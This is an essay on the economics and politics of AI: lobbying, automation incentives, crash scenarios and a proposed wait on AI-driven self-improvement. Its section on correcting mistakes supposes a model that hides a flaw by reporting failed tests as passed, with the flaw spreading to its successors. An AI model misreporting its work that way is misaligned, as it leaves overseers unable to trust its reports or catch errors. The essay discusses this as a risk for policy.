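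Companies have spent money to win political support. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others set up Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who opposed strict AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

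The industry's largest aim was to stop American states from making their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them.

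Some of the companies' arguments were reasonable. Fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, and a small developer would find this harder than Google would. The Senate vote also shows that lobbying and dependence on growth had not yet taken away politicians' freedom to act. CBS News reported worries about a Democratic "crackdown" after the November elections, so investors evidently think they could lose. The politics only partly resembles Hughes's case. IG Farben wanted the state to guarantee a product that customers would not pay for, while AI companies have mostly asked to be left alone.

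That could change if they ran short of money. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for loans to buy chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and the White House's AI adviser said there would be no federal bailout. But governments say the same about banks, and they tend to change their minds when a large one is about to fail. Broadcom has already guaranteed part of the value of $63 billion of equipment for Anthropic. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor quoted by UA.News, warns that such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system. A government would find it harder to refuse help if a failure threatened to spread through that system.

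### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge described the difficulty for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Others soon called this the Collingridge dilemma. A simpler version of the problem appears in Arthur's model, where a subsidy works best before anyone knows which technology should receive it.

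Collingridge thought governments would never predict well enough to choose correctly at the start, so they should favour technologies and contracts that leave room to correct a mistake. For example, if a danger became obvious next spring, Anthropic could largely leave its computing agreements with xAI within three months. It could not leave about $161 billion of equipment leases linked to Broadcom, which neither side can cancel unless the other defaults. A regulator could ask for more contracts like the xAI agreements without knowing anything about future models. These would probably cost more, because suppliers want to be paid for the risk that the customer will leave.

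The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds, because people can know some of the dangers early, as they did with AI-assisted hacking, and still do little. In that case the obstacle is disagreement about what to do, and waiting for better information is an excuse.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that late action could also become harder if governments and companies come to need people less. They think this need is part of why these institutions serve people. A state needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders, and a company needs staff, who can strike. This gives people power even between elections. If AI systems did most of the work, states could live on taxes from a few AI companies, and companies could ignore a strike. People could still vote, but they would have much less leverage to back up their votes.

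Each employer replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, and each government welcomes the growth, so the process can happen without AI rebelling or anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues add that the changes reinforce one another, because companies that earn more from AI can lobby for rules that let them use it more widely, and people who get their news and advice from AI may object less.

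The obvious comparison is with countries that live on oil, where many rulers need little from their citizens and largely ignore them. But Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed democratic. Pensioners are also a problem for the argument. Most do no paid work, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners rely on judges, civil servants and police officers who are people and expect to grow old themselves. If machines did those jobs as well, pensioners' votes might protect them less.

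Little of this has happened so far. The United States still gets most of its federal revenue from taxes on people's incomes and wages, and voters can still hinder AI companies. The argument gives reason to expect that voters will find this harder later. This is Hughes's claim about timing, applied to political power instead of capital.

### Local resistance

Residents have stopped or delayed some data centres by objecting to their noise and their demand for water and electricity. By early 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes. That August, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project that Amazon had been expected to use. The developer revised the plan and continued with it outside the city.

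Texas paused approvals for data centres in August 2026. The pause does not affect data centres already running, and companies can build in other states that allow it. It can still matter a great deal to a company that has promised investors new capacity by a certain date. Opposition has also changed the terms on which companies build. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need.

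Most of these residents want the data centre to go somewhere else or to stop raising their bills. A company can satisfy them without changing the models it trains.

### What a crash would leave behind

Funders have abandoned AI before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on the field for a British research council, and most British universities lost their AI funding. Another slump came in the late 1980s, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed. These were expensive computers built for the AI programs of the time. Research continued with less money, and many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and worked on narrower problems such as speech recognition, often using statistical methods instead of hand-written rules. The slump seems to have changed their methods and aims for a while, but the search for general intelligence resumed when funding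 recovered.

AI had few customers and little equipment in those years. The railway and telecoms companies were closer to AI's present position, because they had borrowed heavily to build things that outlasted the companies themselves. In 1846 alone, the British Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new railway. Share prices then collapsed, and companies never built about a third of the lines authorised during the boom. But they finished more than 6,000 miles, and trains kept running on them after the shareholders had lost their money.

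American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed. When Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, it listed assets of more than $22 billion, and a Singaporean company later bought over 60% of the business for $250 million. As in the worked example, the new owner could sell capacity at prices that would never have paid for the cables. Cheap capacity later helped video companies send films over the internet. The crash bankrupted many of the companies that built the network, but the network continued to serve the same purpose.

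Newer chips can make today's AI chips uneconomic within several years, whereas a railway cutting is still useful after a century and fibre lasts for decades. Data centres' buildings and grid connections would survive a long slump better than the machines inside. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, cited by UA.News, thinks Google's specialised chips would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. If the slump lasted long enough, engineers would also leave for other work, and AI would lose much of what Hughes meant by momentum.

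A short crash would probably only delay AI development. Alphabet or Microsoft could buy bankrupt rivals' data centres cheaply and train the same kind of model for the same customers, with fewer competitors. If a government rescued the developers to protect the banks, the delay might be brief.

Large technical systems can lose momentum, however. Geels complained in *Transformations of large technical systems* that most research stopped once such systems had gathered momentum and did not ask how anyone overcame it. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, add later stages in which people rebuild a mature system, fight over it or let it shrink. Something similar happened to the German fuel plants after 1945. They changed purpose because their owners could no longer make petrol from coal but had petroleum to refine. A crash in AI could lower the price of computing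 enough for universities and hospitals to rent capacity they could not have justified before. They would need money when everyone else was cutting back, and it would probably have to come from public funds.

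## What decides which uses of AI get developed

A small software company that sells to hospitals can afford to build one new AI product next year. It could build a program that answers the switchboard without staff, or one that helps nurses notice which patients are getting worse. Both would use the same kind of model and the same engineers. The company will probably build whichever it expects to earn more from, and thousands of decisions like this determine which AI products people can buy. These decisions concern the direction of AI more than its speed, and economists study them as directed technical change.

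### Why researchers follow the leader

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can get an input, such as energy, from a clean technology (c) or a dirty one (d). Each researcher chooses one of them to improve, and those who succeed earn the profit on a better machine for one period. The relative profit from clean research is

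Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d).

Π is the profit a researcher can expect, and η is the chance that the research succeeds. The next term compares the prices, p, of the two inputs, since a higher price attracts researchers to that input. L is the number of workers using each technology, which measures the market for new machines. A is each technology's productivity in the previous period, which matters because researchers improve on existing machines. The exponent contains α, the share of machines in production, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third in their numerical example.

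Suppose the dirty technology is twice as productive and research is equally likely to succeed in either. Which one researchers choose then depends on how easily buyers can switch between the two, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 4, buyers respond to a 1% fall in one input's relative price by buying about 4% more of it relative to the other. The clean input costs more, which doubles the relative profit from clean research. But only one worker uses clean machines for every four who use dirty ones, and clean researchers start with machines half as good. Clean research is therefore a quarter as profitable (2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4), so all researchers work on the dirty technology and its lead grows.

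Researchers favor the leading technology only when the products can replace each other. If buyers instead needed both inputs together, as a car needs both an engine and brakes, the shortage of the clean input would raise its price so much that, with an ε of 0.5, clean research would be about 1.26 times as profitable.

### Turning the researchers round

Suppose that a year's research improves a technology by 10% if everyone works on it. Since the leading technology will be another 10% ahead by the end of the year, clean research is only 1/4.4 as profitable for the first person to switch. To get everyone to switch, the government has to add more than $3.40 to each dollar of profit from clean research.

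The government can pay less each year as the clean technology catches up. By the fifth year $1.05 is enough, and by the eighth $0.16. After eight years the clean technology is about 7% ahead. Research on it then pays better even without help, so the researchers will stay when the government withdraws the subsidy, whereas a subsidy that only hides a product's cost works only while it lasts.

If the government waits, everyone keeps improving the dirty technology in the meantime:

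| Delay | Dirty technology's lead at the start | Subsidy per dollar of profit in the first year | Years of subsidy | Years to achieve one year's normal growth | Total cost (no delay = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 1 | $3.40 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 years | 3.2 to 1 | $10.41 | 13 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 10 years | 5.2 to 1 | $28.60 | 18 | 10 | 9.3 |

A five-year delay adds five years of subsidy, each at a higher rate than any year of the original programme. The total cost rises partly because the economy has grown by then. The growth column shows another drawback of switching. Researchers spend several years improving machines that few people use yet.

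Late action is also expensive in Arthur's adoption model, where the government has to win over buyers. Here it only has to win over researchers, and buyers follow when the product improves.

A temporary subsidy isn't always enough. If ε is between 1 and 1.5 (with the same α), researchers stay with the clean technology after the subsidy ends, but people keep buying more of the dirty input as the economy grows. Acemoglu and colleagues also considered inventions, such as filters, that make an existing dirty machine pollute less. Filters never replace the machine, so the government has to subsidise them permanently.

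There is good evidence that inventors respond to prices. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on American air conditioners, which became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after the oil price rises. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022), a review of later studies, also found ample evidence of such effects.

### Replacing workers or helping them

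The same reasoning can apply to AI that replaces workers and AI that extends what they can do. A call centre could buy software that answers customers by itself or software that suggests answers to its staff. If call centres regard the two as close substitutes and the software that replaces staff is ahead, developers will keep improving it. Once it has replaced most call-centre staff, developers also have little reason to make better tools for them.

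Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo argue that companies automate more than is good for society. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* they worried about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace a worker but hardly raise productivity. They would prefer AI that creates new tasks for people, for example by helping teachers adapt lessons to each child. With Andrea Manera, they estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

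Such a gap in taxes can lead a company to automate even when the machine costs more before tax. Suppose, to simplify, that taxes add 30% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software. A task that costs $100 in wages or $120 in software before tax would then cost the company $130 with a worker and $126 with the software. The company would save $4 by automating, even though the software costs $20 more before tax.

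The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks taxes are only one of several reasons for the bias towards automation. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he named the bias after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing job and measure the saving than to redesign the whole business. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

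Brynjolfsson describes the trap as political. As workers become easier to replace, they lose bargaining power and may be unable to get a share of the wealth that machines create. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar concern about states that no longer need their citizens. Brynjolfsson wants governments to treat wages at least as favourably as capital, perhaps by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages. He also wants them to support training, because an employer who trains someone may lose that person to a competitor.

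He also thinks automation is the less valuable choice. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure and free pottery but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new things. This is a good argument against copying existing jobs, but it also creates a difficulty for him. By his own account, technology mostly extended what workers could do over the past two centuries, and median wages rose more than tenfold, without anyone steering AI or most other inventions toward that goal. He replies that newer technologies differ from past ones, which may be true but is still in dispute.

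### When steering beats sharing the money

A government could let companies automate as much as they liked and then share out the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, examined when it would do better to influence the technology itself. Suppose it can choose between two technologies:

| | First technology | Second technology |
|---|---|---|
| Workers receive | 30 | 40 |
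| Owners receive | 70 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 96 |

Companies would choose the first technology because it produces more. If the government can transfer money without waste, it should allow this choice and transfer 12 from owners to workers. Workers would have 42 and owners 58, so both would be better off than with the second technology. But if owners lose 1.50 for every 1 that reaches workers, giving workers 10 would leave owners with 55. Everyone would then do at least as well with the second technology.

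Korinek and Stiglitz show that a tax or subsidy on the choice of technology could produce the result the government wants. The right rate depends on how each invention affects different people's earnings and how much they need the money. They also suggest lower taxes on labour, and note that years of low interest rates had made machines artificially cheap. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* (Institute for New Economic Thinking), Korinek's account for general readers, also suggests giving workers a say in which technology their employer buys and asking applicants for public research money to assess the likely effects on jobs.

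One of their findings suggests why employees might want that say. When workers have bargaining power, a company may choose a less efficient technology because it makes those workers easier to replace.

In the later version of their paper, *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering at first increase as machines reduce the value of labour, but decline beyond a certain point. Preserving the value of work that machines do for almost nothing makes little sense, so redistribution should then replace steering. If AI improves quickly, governments could reach that point before a slow change in research has had much effect.

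In 2018 South Korea cut its tax credit for automation from 7% to 3% for large firms, and companies in the affected industries then installed fewer robots, according to ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi-Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026). ITIF, an American think tank, opposes taxing robots because they raise productivity. The case suggests that taxes affect what companies buy, but redirecting AI would also require someone to develop better tools for workers, and the drop in installations doesn't show that anyone did. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, favour a robot tax for a different reason: today's routine workers can no longer change occupation. The tax would end once those workers have retired.

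### What the usage figures measure

Anthropic regularly publishes figures on how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task, and as augmentation when the user learns, gets feedback or works through the task with Claude. In September 2025, it reported that 77% of business use through its API, which connects Claude to other companies' software, was automation, compared with about half of conversations in its chat product.

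The chat figures have barely moved since. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* puts augmentation at 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026. Automation fell sharply in the API figures, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified, so the fall may not reflect a change in what businesses do. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also found people using the chat product for a wider range of tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use in February, down from 24% three months earlier.

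Those figures do not capture the growth of long tasks that Claude carries out with little supervision. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates how much people leave to Claude's judgement in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the company's chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

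None of these figures measures job losses. A solicitor who delegates a contract with one prompt may spend the time saved on more clients. Another may discuss every clause with Claude, which counts as augmentation, and get so much more done that her firm doesn't replace a colleague who leaves. Anthropic found that people doing tasks from better-paid occupations got more output from Claude but also participated more, taking about one and a half times as many turns in the conversation. It says this looks more like assistance than replacement. In its survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, although the sample excludes infrequent users and people who don't use Claude.

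Anthropic also classifies the conversations with its own model and sees only its own customers. To measure the effect on work, a researcher would have to track employers' hiring, wages and output before and after they adopted a tool, and compare the changes with those at similar employers that didn't adopt it. To find out what developers are aiming for, the researcher would need their training budgets, which developers don't publish in enough detail.

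### Money for safety, science and the public interest

Published figures give a partial idea of priorities. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety research made up about 2% of AI papers between 2017 and 2022. In February 2025, governments, foundations and companies started Current AI, a $400 million fund for AI in the public interest. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together invested that much every four hours or slightly longer.

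The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because much of the companies' equipment also serves scientists, teachers and charities. A count of papers misses safety work that companies never publish, and it doesn't measure how useful the papers are. Some safety work is also ordinary product development, because it makes a model easier to sell.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health research and protection against the risks of AI. The foundation's wealth consists mainly of shares in OpenAI, so its public-interest work depends on the success of the general models that OpenAI sells.

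Much safety research resembles the filter in the variant by Acemoglu and colleagues, because it makes an existing kind of AI less dangerous without offering a replacement. If the comparison holds, a few years of generous funding would not be enough, because developers would still earn more by improving capability after the funding ended. Research into a different and safer kind of AI could become self-supporting, but only if customers found that AI good enough to use instead.

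### What solar power shows

Solar power is an encouraging example of subsidies changing a technology's direction. In 2000 Germany required grid operators to buy solar electricity at a high price fixed for twenty years. People put panels on their roofs, and manufacturers, especially in China, built larger factories to supply them, often with help from their governments. The price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. China stopped its national subsidies for new large solar farms in 2021, but developers kept building more of them.

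This fits the model's prediction that support can become unnecessary. However, German subsidies went mainly to people buying panels, and much of the progress came from making panels in larger numbers. It also shows that one country can do a great deal alone. German households paid for the early panels, and buyers in Pakistan now benefit from the low price without signing any agreement.

AI that helps workers would be harder for governments to promote than solar power. Solar electricity does the same job as any other electricity, but a company that wants to cut its wage bill will not accept AI that assists workers as a substitute for AI that replaces them. Officials can also measure a solar farm's output with a meter, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a program helps its user. If a government subsidized "worker-assisting" AI, companies could claim the money by having an employee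 press a button on an otherwise automated system.

Solar power has grown, but world coal use still reached a record in 2024 because demand for energy grew too. Similarly, a subsidy for AI that helps nurses could succeed while other developers kept automating office work.

### Whether markets choose better than planners

Many economists would let the market decide which uses of AI get developed. Friedrich Hayek argued that no official can gather what millions of people know about their own needs and circumstances. Prices let people act on that knowledge without explaining it to anyone. A hospital software company, for example, knows which tasks its customers complain about, and a ministry probably does not.

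In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers specialised for logical reasoning, and spent roughly $400 million on it. The machines worked, but few customers wanted them because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. A government that had tried in 1982 to delay neural networks by holding back whichever kind of AI looked most promising would also have picked the wrong one.

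It can be hard even to tell which inventions will help workers. Brynjolfsson points out that airlines needed more pilots after the jet engine arrived, even though each pilot could carry far more passengers, because cheaper flights attracted so many more people. Korinek and Stiglitz found that, if machines and workers complement each other, a planner trying to raise wages should favour inventions that make machines more productive. An official who funded anything that sounded helpful to workers could easily overlook those inventions.

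Market incentives are skewed. Tax laws in the United States already favour machines, and companies ignore harms that fall on others. Stiglitz built a model in which companies develop too much labour-saving technology and leave unemployment too high. These failures don't prove that officials would do better. The government in such models knows how every invention affects every worker, which no real government does.

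This is a strong reason to prefer broad incentives to lists of approved products. A government could remove the tax advantage for software without forecasting anything about nurses or switchboards, and companies would still use what they know about their customers. Brynjolfsson prefers tax and training incentives because, he admits, it can be hard in practice to tell a tool that assists people from one that replaces them.

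### One model, many purposes

Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that better fossil-fuel machines do little to improve renewable ones. In AI, one advance can improve products with different uses. A hospital's switchboard program and its assistant program for nurses may both run on Claude, so when Anthropic trains a better model, both improve at the same time.

If every new model in the example improved both technologies by the same percentage, the lead would stay at two to one however long the subsidy lasted. The government would have to add just over $3 to each dollar of profit forever, but it would lose much less by waiting, because the gap would not grow. Real products fall between this case and the original example, because a nursing assistant also needs patient records, a good design and the trust of nurses, and a better switchboard program provides none of these.

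Subsidies for good uses could also speed up general capability. If a government paid schools to buy AI tutors, some of the money would go to the developer of the underlying model, who could spend it on training the next one. Children might learn more, but the new model might also be better at replacing workers. A government that wanted only the first result could fund systems built for one purpose, as AlphaFold was. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that AI researchers start from the needs of a particular field, such as farming, and work with the people affected. But they also cite evidence that applied projects have produced methods useful far outside their own field, so specialised work could still advance general capability.

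But general models are better at some tasks than others, and developers choose some of what they improve. Programming made up 35% of Claude's use in February 2026, according to The Decoder, and customers who pay well for code give developers a reason to train for it. A large health service could also influence training by refusing to buy any model that gives diagnoses without showing how uncertain they are. A developer that trained its next model to meet that condition would probably sell the same model to everyone else.

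## How AI speeds up its own development

AI developers use their own AI programming tools. An engineer at Anthropic who wants to know whether a new training method works can ask Claude to write the code, run a small test and plot the results. If the method is good, the next Claude will be better, and the engineer can give it more of the work on the next test. AI therefore helps with research that leads to better AI, which can then do more of the research. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human involvement, which no model can do yet.

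This loop could make progress faster and faster, or it could weaken over time. Better models find improvements more quickly, but researchers use up the easy ones first.

### When the loop accelerates

Economists have an equation for this, which goes back to Charles Jones's work on economic growth in the 1990s. One common form is

g = c × S^λ × A^(−β).

A is the quality of a technology, g is its growth rate and c is a constant. S is the amount of research effort, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, g falls by about 30% each time A doubles, given the same research effort.

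The returns parameter, r, is λ/β. When growth is steady, the technology doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. For example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Effort had doubled about four times and density about twenty times, so r was about 5. Chip progress still didn't accelerate on its own, because people did the research and companies had to hire more of them.

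If AI does the research, S grows along with A. Suppose that each doubling of A also doubles the research effort, that λ is 1, and that the first doubling takes four months:

| β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 months | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 4 months | 5.7 | 8 | 11.3 |

When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. When r is exactly 1, doublings come at a steady pace. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, though AI still improves. Estimates of r for AI are very uncertain, partly because developers keep most of the necessary figures secret.

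### What could slow it down

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It makes progress in software proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes the work that AI does. If AI quadruples the labour but the company has no more chips for experiments, progress speeds up only about 2.1 times. In the first row of the table, a fixed supply of chips would reduce λ to 0.55 and r to 1.1. The second doubling would then take about 3.9 months instead of 2.8, so the loop would barely accelerate.

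Better algorithms could ease this limit by allowing more experiments on the same chips. But the equation also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, which may be too optimistic. In Demirer and colleagues' model of software production, extra code was a poor substitute for people's work at the later stages.

Some experiments are slow whether a person or an AI designs them. For example, a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and finding out may take weeks of training.

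People can also slow the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast.

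The remaining tenth would probably include deciding what to study. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's most senior staff decide "which problems are worth working on at all". Models are getting better at smaller decisions. Anthropic found that its best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Choosing a problem is harder to test because it may take a year to find out that the choice was wrong.

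### How much AI contributes now

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as they used to, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said Claude multiplied their output by about four. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, recommended that Anthropic use larger samples and more precise questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October some employees claimed in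 informal polls to work up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated these claims as very weak evidence.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. If those tasks took up 26% of researchers' time and Claude did them instantly, research would still go only 1.35 times as fast. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data to suggest that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of 2027. But half a year of self-assessment is weak evidence for that, and the remaining tasks are probably harder.

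In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this because its models were approaching the top scores on its tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was even less confident in the private version, where it wrote that an overall twofold speedup "seems plausible", and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

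Others saw less evidence of a runaway loop. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. That month the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

The most thorough measurement came two months later. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including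 all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more chips for their experiments, and that part of the acceleration should be attributed to those chips. Even if AI caused the purchase, his account implies that limiting chips for experiments would slow the loop without any restrictions on the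 models.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing this evidence could hand rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

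METR's estimate does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because a company could double its pace once and then hold that pace, or slow down as ideas got harder. Showing that r is above 1 would take several rounds in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, without more chips or staff. METR saw no clear bottleneck for the next twelve months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

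### Less time to correct a mistake

Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to report failed tests as passed, and engineers take three months to discover it. If the first model takes 4 months to build, the second 2.8, the third 1.96 and so on, engineers discover a flaw in the first model just after it has helped to finish the second. They discover a flaw in the third when two more generations exist and another is almost ready. By then the flawed model has written code and chosen training data for its successors, so engineers have to work out what else it affected. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic worries that in the full loop misalignment could compound from one generation to the next.

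AI can also speed up safety research, perhaps enough to find a flaw in a week. But parliaments, courts and universities will not work faster just because a developer does. Even if safety research kept pace with capabilities, the public would have less time to decide whether it wanted the next model.

The loop may also affect what AI is good at. Models help most with research whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster or raising a benchmark score. Developers might therefore improve AI's programming sooner than its ability to comfort a patient, even if both were equally useful. METR's figure of two applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR warned that its index might exaggerate the wider improvement.

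### A compulsory wait between generations

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a developer that finished a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety work, and may lengthen it.

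If each generation takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, starting at four months, the total time for endlessly many generations is

4 + 2.8 + 1.96 + … = 4/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 13.3 months.

A fixed wait removes that limit, because endlessly many waits take endlessly long. If research stops during each wait, the total number of months is:

| Generations finished | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
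|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 12.7 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 17.1 | 30.7 | 39.6 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 22.1 | 50.8 | 69.5 |

A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, however fast the research became. The 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. In the example of the hidden flaw, 90 days would be just long enough to find the flaw before the model started work on its successor. This suggests basing the wait on how long good tests take, and lengthening it if models become harder to test.

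The figure of 13.3 months is a mathematical limit, not a forecast. It holds only if the time per generation keeps shrinking by the same ratio, down to a few days and then a few seconds, but real training runs need chips, electricity and time. If r is below 1, there is no such limit for the wait to remove, and the wait is an ordinary delay. For example, with steady four-month generations, a 60-day wait would reduce progress from three generations a year to two.

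Research would also continue during the wait, because the proposal restricts only the new model. With λ at 1, the older model would need 5.6 months for work that the new one could do in 2.8. In 60 days it would do about 35% of that work, so the wait would delay the next generation by only about 30 days. The wait would still prevent infinitely many generations from arriving in a finite time, because every model allowed to do the research would be at least 60 days old, and each further generation would be harder for it to develop than the last. But generations could eventually arrive less than 60 days apart.

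### Objections to the wait

A law limiting how often new models join AI research would have to define a new model. Developers could keep updating an old model in small steps, none of which seemed to advance the frontier. They could also train for longer and make each generation a bigger jump, since the law would not limit how much better each new model is. The law would also have to separate capability research from safety research, but a program that finds errors in training data could make the next model both more honest and better at mathematics.

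Under Anthropic's voluntary version, the company draws this line itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders would not know whether it had followed the rule. A regulator could do better by inspecting records of which model ran which jobs and protecting employees who report violations. METR's weeks at Anthropic suggest that visitors can learn a lot if a company cooperates. But Mowshowitz writes that evaluators placed inside AI companies have not received the employee-like access they were promised, and a company that wanted to cheat would give them less.

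Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, distrusts the regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes him complaining that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could stop it, and that large developers would end up writing the rules. A wait for frontier models would not burden a small company until it built one. His objection is stronger against the agency's power to extend the wait, because an official could use that power to favour one developer over another.

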